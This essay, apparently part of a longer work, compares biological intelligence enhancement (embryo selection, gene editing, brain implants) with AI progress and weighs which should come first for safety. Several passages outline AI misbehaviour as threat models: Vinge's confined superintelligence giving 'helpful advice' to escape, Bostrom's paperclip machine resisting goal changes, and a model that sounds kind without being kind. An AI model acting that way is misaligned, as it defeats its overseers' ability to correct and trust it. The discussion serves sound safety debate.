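Embryo selection is the form of biological enhancement whose effect is easiest to calculate. A couple using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) may have several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and compute a *polygenic score*, which adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. The couple then implant the embryo with the highest score. The average gain over picking one at random is

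gain = *k* × *s*

where *s* is the spread (the standard deviation) of the predicted trait among the embryos, and *k* is how many such spreads the best of *n* random draws lies above the average. For a bell curve, *k* is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated what this might mean for intelligence, setting *s* at 7.5 IQ points. That figure follows if common genetic variants account for half of the variation in IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its variance is 225, and half of that is 112.5. Only about half of the genetic variation in a population occurs between children of the same parents, which leaves 56.25, the square of 7.5. The best of ten embryos then gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post on the paper, compares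 this to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

That calculation assumes a perfectly accurate score for those variants, and real scores are much less accurate. If a score explains a share *R*² of the variation among unrelated people, and works equally well within families, then *s* is 15 × √(*R*²/2). *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, estimates that existing scores explain 4.9% of the variation and that such a score could never explain more than 14%. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used a higher ceiling of about 33%.

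Companies have since produced better scores. One company tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with an increase of 0.36 standard deviations on a short reasoning test, or about 0.46 after correcting for the test's unreliability. The last two rows of the table use these results, again with the assumption that the spread of scores among siblings is 0.71 times the spread in the population.

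| Score | Spread *s* | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed | 7.5 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Explains 33% | 6.1 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| Explains 14% | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| Explains 4.9% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Company's score, uncorrected | 3.8 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Company's score, corrected | 4.8 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 12.1 |

A reasonable estimate for ten embryos is therefore six or seven points, a little over half of the 2014 figure. The corrected result is above the sceptic's supposed ceiling, but measurement error may explain most of the difference. A short test measures intelligence imprecisely, so a ceiling estimated from such tests is too low for the underlying ability. The company keeps its algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce the score. The score also worked less well for people without European ancestry.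 Among African Americans it kept about two-thirds of its effect, which would reduce the gain from 7.4 points to about five.

Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, sells predictions of this kind. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company's model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the lowest and the highest, the gain over a random choice is about half that, or seven points, which fits the table, though customers might mistake the full gap for the gain.

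Even seven points is optimistic for most couples, because few get ten healthy embryos. With five embryos, the gain falls to between five and six points. Also, according to the sceptical essay, when someone takes an IQ test twice, thirty days apart, the two scores differ by eight points on average.

It is also unclear how accurate the predictions will prove. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that some early scores reflected the advantages of well-off families as well as the effects of genes, so companies need to test them on siblings. But adult siblings are still a substitute for embryos. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, calls polygenic screening experimental and says most of the data come from models rather than from children. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found only modest differences between embryos in their scores for breast cancer,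 and does not support using such screening on its own in routine care. According to Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, professional organisations have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, while scientists are divided. Parents can nevertheless buy the service. CBS News reported in December 2026, in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, that Nucleus offers predictions about intelligence, height, eye colour and some 2,000 hereditary diseases.

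A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained 11.5 points and the spread stayed the same, about nine times as many people would have an IQ above 145. With a gain of 7.4 points, it would be four or five times as many. But if only one child in ten came from a selected embryo and gained 7.4 points, the number would rise by only about 35%. The extra scientists would be welcome, but people of their ability already exist. Shulman and Bostrom expected "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over fifty years.

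They saw more potential in *iterated embryo selection*. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into sperm and eggs, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Each round might take six months or less, so ten generations could fit into about five years. Bostrom thought the resulting people might on average equal or exceed the most intelligent human in history. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), suggested that this might be the only form of human enhancement, apart from uploading, with effects large enough to matter to AI development.

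Nobody can yet do it in humans. An expert whom Bostrom quoted in 2014 thought human sperm and eggs from stem cells might be 10 or even 50 years away. The children would also be less closely related to their parents, which could put many people off. And after five years of rapid selection in the laboratory, the first child would still take another twenty years to grow up.

### Drugs, stimulation and gene editing

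Only a method that works on adults could avoid the wait. Drugs are the most familiar candidate, but they have achieved little. Caffeine and prescription stimulants help people who are tired, and some help people with attention disorders, but in healthy, rested adults the gains on cognitive tests are small and depend on the drug and the task. Bostrom called the effects of existing smart drugs marginal and generally dubious. Even hopeful guesses have been modest. The researcher Gwern Branwen told the organisers of the 2014 reading group that he would not be surprised if creatine, a food supplement, gave ordinary people three extra IQ points.

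Electrical stimulation of the brain has helped patients more than healthy people. Electrodes implanted deep in the brain can let a person with Parkinson's disease get up and walk. But Bostrom cited a study in which patients with such implants did worse than others on verbal fluency, attention and memory. A healthy person would need a very large benefit to accept that risk and the surgery. Researchers have also passed weak currents through the scalps of healthy volunteers, but the effects on thinking were small and inconsistent, and neither method has produced anyone like Yudkowsky's Specialists.

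Gene editing has not yet enhanced anyone's intelligence either. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, but he was trying to make them resistant to HIV. Intelligence is much harder to edit because so many genetic variants affect it that changing one would make almost no difference, and changing hundreds would multiply the chance of a harmful mistake. In adults, the edits would also have to reach many cells in a brain that has finished growing. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, says some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford, though the effects on the species remain unclear.

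Ordinary social progress has probably done more than any of these. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, perhaps because of better nutrition, smaller families and less exposure to lead. Researchers disagree about the causes and about how much intelligence itself rose. Over 25 years, that rate adds up to about 7.5 points, as much as a couple can now hope to gain by choosing among ten embryos.

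Algernon's Law fits the drugs and the stimulation fairly well, since these simple interventions have brought either small benefits or noticeable drawbacks. It applies less clearly to embryo selection, which relies on thousands of small genetic differences that people already have. Higher scores within the normal range seem to go with slightly better health on the whole, and with no obvious drawback. But nobody has made a person with far more of these variants than anyone has had before, and drawbacks might appear only then.

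### What decided the race

Yudkowsky was right about speed. By the end of 2026, machines had proved famous conjectures, while no biological method had given anybody abilities beyond the normal human range. If a couple had selected an embryo for intelligence in March 2025, the child would be about a year old now. Since that month, METR's time horizon for the best AI models has risen from about one hour of skilled work to as much as 27 hours.

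Developers have released new AI models every few months, while a human generation takes twenty to thirty years. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody can convert hours of programming into IQ points.

However, the appendix's plainer reason, that AI was easy to invest in and accelerate, explains more of what happened than the one-stage cycle does. For most of the period since 1998, AI did little to improve AI. Unenhanced people did the work, and their advantage was that they could experiment freely. A failed training run wastes money and a few weeks, whereas an experiment on a child takes two decades to produce a result and may ruin a life if it fails. The feedback that Yudkowsky expected seems to have become important only recently, as in METR's findings at Anthropic.

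Vinge was wrong if his claim was about improving brains, but it is easier to defend if it was about computers and networks, which is mostly what he meant by amplification. He said that the Internet was progressing faster than any other such tool and that people vastly underestimated it. It is less clear whether its users have become superhuman in any useful sense. His forecast also didn't specify whether machines or enhanced humans would come first. He said only that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

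It is hard to see a realistic way that biological enhancement could have outpaced machines. To produce 25-year-old scientists today, parents would have had to select embryos in about 2000, before anyone had a useful genetic score for intelligence. Even in 2014, scores from the studies that the reading group listed could predict only 1 or 2% of the variation. By the formula above, using a score that explains 2% to choose the best of ten embryos adds about two IQ points. More money might have produced better scores some years earlier, but the selected children would still have needed about 25 years to become scientists.

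AI could instead have been much harder to build. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority of the participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, which might put the computers of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, so at one every eighteen months, hardware would catch up in about 2042. One or two generations of selected children could grow up by then if parents had started early enough. Vinge thought progress in hardware might stall sooner, which would have given enhanced people much longer. A political halt to AI lasting several decades could still give them more time, and Bostrom expected genetically enhanced people to become important if machine intelligence did not arrive until well after 2050.

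The other possibility was a treatment that made adults much cleverer. Yudkowsky's estimate of 2015 for re-engineered adults shows that he took something like it seriously. If it had worked, the human cycle might have taken a few years instead of twenty-five. But computer scientists would have become cleverer too, and unless they chose to hold back, they would have used some of their new intelligence to build better machines, which would have reduced human enhancement's lead over machines.

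## Which should come first for safety

Someone who was sure that machines would overtake enhanced humans could still want enhanced humans to come first. Which order is safer depends on what else might go wrong in the meantime and on how the first superhuman minds would treat everyone else. In the early 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought machines should come first, mainly because they feared nanotechnology. Yudkowsky now wants governments to stop the development of advanced AI, partly to give enhanced humans time to come first.

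### The race against nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wanted to build a seed AI quickly because he feared nanotechnological weapons. He had thought there was an even chance of advanced nanotechnology by 2012, but he moved the date to 2010 or earlier after reports of breakthroughs and large investments. That became his deadline for the AI, though he preferred 2005.

He believed that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons would lack them. He pictured powerful organisations rushing to develop the military uses, shutting everyone else out, and immediately resorting to blackmail or attack. But he admitted he found it hard to visualise how the world would descend into chaos, which made his scenario a weak basis for such a precise deadline.

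Yudkowsky described comparing actions by multiplying the probability of each future by its value and adding up the results. In his example, one action gives a 50% chance of the singularity and a 30% chance of nanotechnological war, while another gives 45% and 20%. If the singularity counts as +1, war as −1 and everything else as 0, the first action scores 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second is better even though it makes the singularity less likely. Yudkowsky said that he used only rough magnitudes and never did the arithmetic.

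The same method would have favoured delay if he had thought AI likely to cause a catastrophe of its own. But he wrote that life as we know it ends "either when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds", and he counted the second outcome as winning. He also rather doubted that it mattered whether a grown-up mind had started out as a baby human or a baby AI. If it didn't matter, there was no safety reason to wait for enhanced humans.

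Enhancement appears in the plan mostly as a fallback in case nanotechnology came first. Survivors might live in space stations, and programmers might prepare a crude seed AI in advance to run on the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. If that failed, he suggested "emergency neurotranscendence", in which doctors would attach tiny devices to someone's neurons in the hope of making them clever enough to write the AI or otherwise save humanity. He recognized that devices that work safely inside a body are much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably arrive first.

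He also proposed a harmless form of enhancement that people could try straight away. Volunteers would watch images of their own brain activity and learn to notice when they were rationalising (inventing reasons for what they already wanted to believe). He called such people "Zetetics" and hoped they might be unusually hard to corrupt. He gave them only a marginal role in the plan, but returned to a similar hope 25 years later.

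### One danger instead of two

Bostrom made a more general argument for machines first in his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. It has four premises, and he left the last one unstated:

1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later.
2. Other new technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology, could also destroy humanity.
3. A superintelligence could remove those other dangers, but people who survived nanotechnology would still have to face superintelligence.
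4. Building a superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people do it.

Bostrom argued that if people built superintelligence before nanotechnology, they would face only the danger from superintelligence, rather than the dangers from both. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose that *s* is the probability that building a superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and *n* is the probability that something else destroys humanity while people wait. The chance of survival is 1 − *s* if they build it now and (1 − *n*)(1 − *s*) if they wait. Waiting is worse whenever *n* is above zero, however dangerous superintelligence may be, unless it is certain to kill everyone anyway. But suppose that people use the time to make superintelligence safer, and the risk falls to *s′*. Waiting is then the safer choice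 if

(1 − *n*)(1 − *s′*) > 1 − *s*

The table shows how low the later risk must be for waiting to pay off. All the percentages are hypothetical.

| Risk from other dangers while waiting | If superintelligence is 20% risky now | If it is 50% risky now | If it is 80% risky now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | below 19.2% | below 49.5% | below 79.8% |
| 10% | below 11.1% | below 44.4% | below 77.8% |
| 30% | no reduction is enough | below 28.6% | below 71.4% |

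The more dangerous superintelligence is now, the smaller the reduction in danger needed to justify waiting. Someone who puts the danger at 80% should accept a 10% risk from other causes while waiting if the delay reduces the danger by a little more than two percentage points. Bostrom's reasoning can therefore support either haste or a long delay, depending on the estimates used.

Companies' spending on AI supports the first premise, that somebody will build a superintelligence sooner or later, but that premise is no reason to hurry. Campaigners for a halt also dispute it, at least for the next few decades. The second premise has proved wrong about timing, because nobody has the nanotechnological weapons that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared. Nuclear war is still possible, so *n* is not zero, but it is hard to argue that people need a superintelligence within a few years to escape some other danger.

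The third premise is true only of a superintelligence with the right goals. Bostrom argued that a machine would keep good goals once it had them. If its top goal is X, and it foresees that wanting Y instead would make X less likely, it has no reason to change, just as a true friend would not take a pill that made him want to hurt you. Bostrom therefore advised designers to give a superintelligence an explicit top goal. But developers now train their most capable systems rather than write out their goals, so they cannot check that the goal is right by reading a line of code. The argument also applies equally to bad goals. Bostrom's example was a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips and which would resist any attempt to change that goal.

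Bostrom himself identified the weakness in the fourth premise. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he repeated the case for building superintelligence before nanotechnology but pointed out that it assumes the danger stays the same over time. If people are learning how to control such a machine, waiting may be better.

### What human motives are worth

There are two main safety arguments for enhancing humans before building superintelligent machines. Cleverer people might work out how to make such a machine safe, and an enhanced human starts with human motives, whereas a machine might have any goal.

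Vinge had hoped in 1993 that intelligence amplification would be a clearly safer route. After reviewing his own proposals, he concluded only that they might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge similarly thought that software for running teams would strengthen whoever made the rules if it were used in a political setting.

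Vinge was also unsure that human motives were an advantage. People evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, even when losers can now copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He thought that a creature built from scratch might be much kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

This is a good reason not to assume that an enhanced person would be safe, but it gives little support for expecting a machine to be safer. A machine without human aggression may also lack human sympathy. Today's language models also aren't built from scratch in Vinge's sense, since developers train them on human writing, including a great deal about deception and revenge.

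Another doubt about enhanced humans is that Bostrom's argument about stable goals may not apply to them. He limited it to minds with a clear top goal and noted that people often have only a shifting mixture of drives and ideals. A kind person who became vastly more intelligent and powerful might therefore not remain kind. Yudkowsky observed in 2000 that power had corrupted some people in history but not others.

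Vinge did not think locking up a superintelligent machine would work. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years of their own time, the captives could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. If he was right, safety depends mostly on what the first superhuman mind wants. A human mind has an advantage here, but only if people choose it well and increase its abilities slowly enough to notice any changes.

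### Speeding up the right things

Bostrom's 2014 analysis started from a principle he called *differential technological development*, which is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that increase existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. A government that followed it might fund better vaccines while restricting work on more infectious viruses. The restrictions would not have to be permanent, because the aim is to have the protection before the threat.

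*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's reasoning from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applies this principle to two possible policies: slowing machine superintelligence and slowing the enhancement of human thinking. The second is harder to judge because enhanced people would work on both the threat and protections against it. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, an illustrated guide to the book, better human brains could speed up progress in AI and brain emulation.

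Suppose researchers need 30 years to build a superintelligence and 40 years to learn how to control one. The superintelligence would arrive ten years too early. If enhancement doubles the speed of all research, researchers build it in 15 years but still need 20 to learn how to control it. If enhancement instead doubles the speed of AI research and triples the speed of control research, the control method is ready after about 13 years, before the superintelligence. With these figures, the control method is ready in time only if the speedup factor for control research is at least a third larger than the one for AI research.

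Bostrom thought there was some reason to expect such a difference. AI developers can learn from failed attempts and benefit from faster computers, whereas people may have only one chance to control a superintelligence. Controlling it therefore depends more on foresight, which cleverer people should be better at. But faster progress leaves fewer years to learn from experience.

Bostrom also distinguished dangers that grow with time from dangers that come with a particular step. Each year in a world with nuclear weapons adds some chance of nuclear war, so getting through that period quickly reduces the total risk. Creating a superintelligence is more like crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He cautiously favoured enhancement because it might produce people better prepared for that step.

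### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky's reversal took more than twenty years, and he was concerned about safety well before he called for a halt. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he says he spent several years trying to create AI as quickly as possible before he recognised that safe goals would not come automatically. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose company Webmind was trying to build general AI, recalls that Yudkowsky visited the company in 2000 and urged its staff to consider stopping, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed Goertzel Flare, the programming language he was designing for his own AI.

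In the same year, Yudkowsky asked a rival to slow down and published a plan to build a superintelligence by 2010. If the first superintelligence decides everything, a person who trusts only his own project has reason both to hurry and to hold others back. The Singularity Institute therefore aimed to build a Friendly AI itself.

The larger change was from opposing regulation to asking everyone to stop. In 2000 Yudkowsky told supporters to be prepared to oppose regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on training large new AI models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, announced in January 2024 that it would prioritise an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published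 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Decoder, in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would call the book a success only if it helped to bring about an effective treaty to shut AI down.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and that they still dream of transhumanist futures. They disagree with the younger Yudkowsky about the order. They want governments to halt AI first, then scientists to make some people more intelligent, and then those people to design a safe superintelligence.

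In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain what they expect from enhanced researchers. They think the *alignment problem*, giving an AI goals that are good for people, is solvable but far too hard for anyone now alive. They compare the problem to alchemy. Alchemists could in principle have told whether they knew how to turn lead into gold or only believed they did, but they reliably fooled themselves. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but a mistake with a superintelligence might kill everyone.

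Albert Einstein worked out general relativity from fairly little evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks on satellites with those on the ground. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. These people resemble the Zetetics of 2000, but they are now central to the plan instead of marginal.

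His view of human motives has also changed. He and Soares write that humans come "pre-aligned", since even the cleverest share the basic social motives of other people. They would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. They accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab, the same worry as Vinge's sinister elite. But they think this danger would be far more manageable than a superintelligence with incomprehensible drives.

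The plan also needs a particular kind of intelligence, the self-knowledge never to be overconfident in a new field. Such self-knowledge is unusual, and nobody has shown that raising IQ would produce it. Even Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that never worked.

### Who would be enhanced, and how

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, has done much of the work on how to carry out the human part of the plan. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean in mental ability. That is equivalent to an IQ of 205, which about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. He set the goal this high because he thought making AI safe requires philosophical work beyond the ability of anyone now alive.

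| Method | What Benson-Tilsen expects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering the genome of an embryo | more than 50 IQ points | giving the cell the chemical marks it needs for healthy development; the child must then grow up |
| Editing genes in adult brains | 30 to 45 points at the very best | getting the edits into enough cells without damaging DNA |
| Connecting brain areas through implants | possibly large | needs over a million connections; implants have fewer than 10,000 and kill neurons |
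| Brain emulation | potentially very large | little is known about the slower processes in neurons; values might change in the copy |

Brain emulation is the least attractive option for safety. Benson-Tilsen warned that a half-finished emulation might be a major advance in AI, which the plan is meant to delay. He preferred engineering embryos because that method starts from a normal human brain, though he acknowledged that a baby cannot consent.

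Even his preferred method would leave the typical child well short of his goal of seven standard deviations, since a gain of 50 points is only 3.3. If the children otherwise varied as much as other people, about one in 8,000 would reach seven, or around 120 in a million. That might be enough for a research institute, but producing a million children this way would be a very large programme, and nobody has yet produced even one.

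*HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), on human intelligence amplification (HIA), assumes that everyone would have access to the method. Benson-Tilsen thinks offering it only to good people would be largely infeasible and ethically very troubling. Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine a carefully chosen team, and their assurance about its members' motives depends on that selection. A method open to everyone would also enhance people who want to build AI.

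In a LessWrong discussion, *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one participant asked why somebody with an IQ of 200 should be able to control an AI with an IQ of 2,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's answer is that enhanced people would need to understand minds well enough to design a machine that was not hostile, rather than outwit one that was. An engineer can likewise design a safe bridge without being stronger than it. This answers the objection only if people can be confident that a design is safe before anyone runs it.

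### Whether enhanced people would build AI faster

Benson-Tilsen has argued both sides of this question, and he says that he doesn't believe many of the arguments he gives against enhancement. One of his arguments in favour, in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), is a reversal test. He doesn't think making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and since the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, he concludes that more would probably help.

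His answer to that question is the weak point. If AI would kill everyone unless somebody solved a problem that nobody can now solve, a less intelligent population might well be safer, because it would take longer to build the AI. But it would also take longer to solve the problem, so the result of the test depends on Bostrom's question of which kind of research would speed up more.

Benson-Tilsen makes a better case when he argues that building an AI that does harm takes fewer ideas than building one that does good, so greater human intelligence should help more with the harder task. Similarly, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He adds that enhanced scientists might cure cancer and slow aging without AI, which would weaken the main public argument for building it quickly. Very intelligent people might also see the danger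 and make it embarrassing to work on AI.

In his second essay he distinguishes two kinds of AI research. "Red" research uses big training runs to scale up ideas already known to work. "Blue" research looks for new ideas, which people can do with ordinary computers and conversation. Blue research and safety research both depend on difficult ideas, so enhancement might speed up both. It might help regulation much less, because politicians need time to understand the danger and negotiate, and most of them would not be enhanced. Companies and governments might even hurry to finish their own AI before other people's enhanced children grew up.

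He also observes that talented people still choose to work on AI despite years of public warnings, partly because it pays well. This counts against his hope that cleverer people would refuse. Much cleverer people might act differently, but relying on their refusal would be safer with some evidence that more intelligent people are more likely to refuse.

### Whether a pause would last

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that enhancement would take too long unless AI development stopped, and write that it "is not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032." Even researchers well past Einstein's level would need years or decades to solve the problem, and they could not win a race against companies that ignored the problem. A contributor to *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, another forum discussion, therefore prefers to enhance adults. But the most promising method for adults has the lower ceiling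 in Benson-Tilsen's survey, and nobody has shown that it works in people.

Suppose doctors could safely engineer embryos in 2030, which is very optimistic. The first children would turn 25 in 2055, and if they then needed 15 years to solve the alignment problem, the pause would have to last until 2070. As of December 2026, no government had agreed to even a short worldwide pause.

Vinge thought that such a halt was impossible. He argued that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so great that banning it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In his own rules of 2000, Yudkowsky advised assuming that at least one person in any large group will take the action you are worried about. He would need to explain why that rule doesn't apply to a treaty lasting forty years.

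The best reply is that building frontier AI takes more than one determined person. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find the data centres. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this makes Red research easier to regulate. But Blue research could continue almost unseen, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability. This is a serious problem if, as Kaplan judges, algorithms have recently contributed more than computing power. A limit on computing power that worked in the first year of a pause might be far too high by the tenth, so governments would have to keep lowering it or restrict the research itself.

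Benson-Tilsen argues for working on enhancement anyway, because delaying AI "only helps if you have an out". If nobody prepared during a pause, people would face the same danger later, as premise four of Bostrom's argument assumed. Yudkowsky and Soares also call enhancement the most promising of several options that people should explore during a pause, though they are very uncertain that it would work. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they invite biologists, investors and policymakers to help, and suggest that smarter people might also be better at designing treaties.

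### Leaving the research to AI

Developers could instead use AI to do the safety research, which would avoid the need to raise enhanced children or maintain a forty-year treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve a problem too hard for the best human researchers would have to be clever enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check whether its solution was safe.

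The mathematical proofs of 2026 weaken the first objection because the systems that produced them are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. An AI evidently does not have to surpass people at everything to solve a problem that they could not, though these systems may still be dangerous in other ways.

The second objection has held up better. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but no program can certify that an AI will behave well once it is powerful enough to escape correction. In METR's evaluations, models coded well but failed to design useful tests of AI, which is part of safety research. Models should therefore be able to help with safety work that has a measurable target, such as reducing how often a model gives a particular kind of false answer, but they are least reliable at deciding which targets matter.

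Checking would be difficult with enhanced humans too. If someone with an IQ of 205 said that a design for a superintelligence was safe, ordinary people might be unable to follow the proof. They would have to rely on the designer's honesty and on other enhanced people's opinions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this reliance is reasonable because people can usually understand one another's reasoning and have some ability to tell who is kind. People have little experience of judging an AI's character, and a model that has learned to sound kind may not be kind.

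Bostrom asks whether enhanced humans would speed up safety work more than they speed up AI, and the same question applies to AI systems that do research. METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that these systems are already speeding up AI development, but there is no comparable measurement for safety work. If AI helps most with tasks where a computer can check the answer, it will tend to speed up the building of more capable systems more than the judgements needed to make them safe, which is the opposite of what differential technological development recommends.

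## Whether people could keep pace by joining with machines

Yudkowsky and Bostrom mostly wrote about enhanced people and superintelligent machines as separate beings, one of which would come first. If people could join their brains to AI and become superintelligent along with it, neither could get ahead of the other. People in Silicon Valley call this "the Merge". Vance describes it as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine story about the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink.

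### Kurzweil, Musk and Altman

Ray Kurzweil has given the most detailed forecast. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and exchange signals with the neurons. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expected that people would start linking the upper layers of the cortex to remote computers in the 2030s, and that these computers would work as additional cortex. He compared this to the growth of our ancestors' brains, which made language possible, but argued that the skull would not limit the new expansion. People would not have to compete with the machines, because the machines would be part of them and do most of their thinking.

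Musk's reasons are more defensive. At a Neuralink presentation in 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough connection would give them the option of going along with it. The problem, in his view, is that people communicate too slowly. In an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he estimated that a person puts out less than one bit a second, averaged over a whole day. He said that talking to a person would be like talking to a tree for an AI that communicates at a trillion bits a second.

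In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman argued that merging with machines was "probably our best-case scenario". He reasoned that two species will fight if both want to be dominant and only one can be. Without a merger, he thought, humans might serve only to start up digital intelligence and then fade into a side branch of evolution. His idea of a merger was loose enough to include either putting electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot.

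Altman, who runs OpenAI, later co-founded Merge Labs to work on the closer kind. OpenAI invested in the company in January 2026, in a funding round of about $250 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). The company wants to combine biological and artificial intelligence to improve human capabilities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. In May 2026, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) contrasted this with his 2017 post, in which he did not expect humanity to stay in its present form for long.

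The three men differ about dates and methods, but their hopes rest on much the same argument:

1. People fall behind machines mainly because the connection between brain and computer is slow.
2. Implants, or something like them, can make the connection fast.
3. A mind made of a person and an AI would keep the person's goals.
4. Such a mind would do as well as an AI working alone.

### What implants can do

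On 28 January 2024 a surgeon removed a small piece of Noland Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. Arbaugh had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016 and had operated a screen with a stick in his mouth. With the implant he could move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. According to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants by November 2026, and American regulators had allowed it to begin the larger kind of trial a company needs before it can ask to sell a device.

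Engineers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. A person selects targets on a screen with *N* possible targets, and the rate is

log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits a second in October 2026, according to Jin's *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026). On a grid of 30 by 30 squares, where each correct selection counts for about 9.8 bits, that rate would be about 69 correct selections a minute after subtracting mistakes. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits a second as the usual rate for able-bodied people with a mouse.

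Typing and speech are further from the normal range. A participant in the BrainGate trials typed 22 words a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers, with 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). For speech, the rate was 62 words a minute in Willett and colleagues' *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023) and 78 in Metzger and colleagues' *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (2023).

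| Task | Results with an implant | People without paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cursor | 11.32 bits a second | 8 to 10 with a mouse |
| Typing | 22 words a minute | about 36 on a phone, 50 on a keyboard |
| Speaking | 62 to 78 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong | about 150 words a minute |

Speech implants have become much more accurate since 2023. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who used a speech implant independently for two years and could work full time. The implant restored an ability other people already have, so by the usual distinction it is a treatment rather than an enhancement.

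The cursor record is the only result in the table that might count as enhancement. Neuralink says only that it beats most people without motor impairments, not that it exceeds the human range. Some of the performance also comes from the software. Neuralink trained an AI model on 50,000 hours of brain signals, and in one demonstration the cursor jumped straight to the target the person seemed to want.

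Contrary Research reports that Neuralink intends to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once it has shown consistent safety in patients. WBHM's *Click, speak, move* reports that Precision Neuroscience, another implant company, is for now aiming for a wireless device that lets a paralysed person operate a phone or computer.

### The risks for a healthy person

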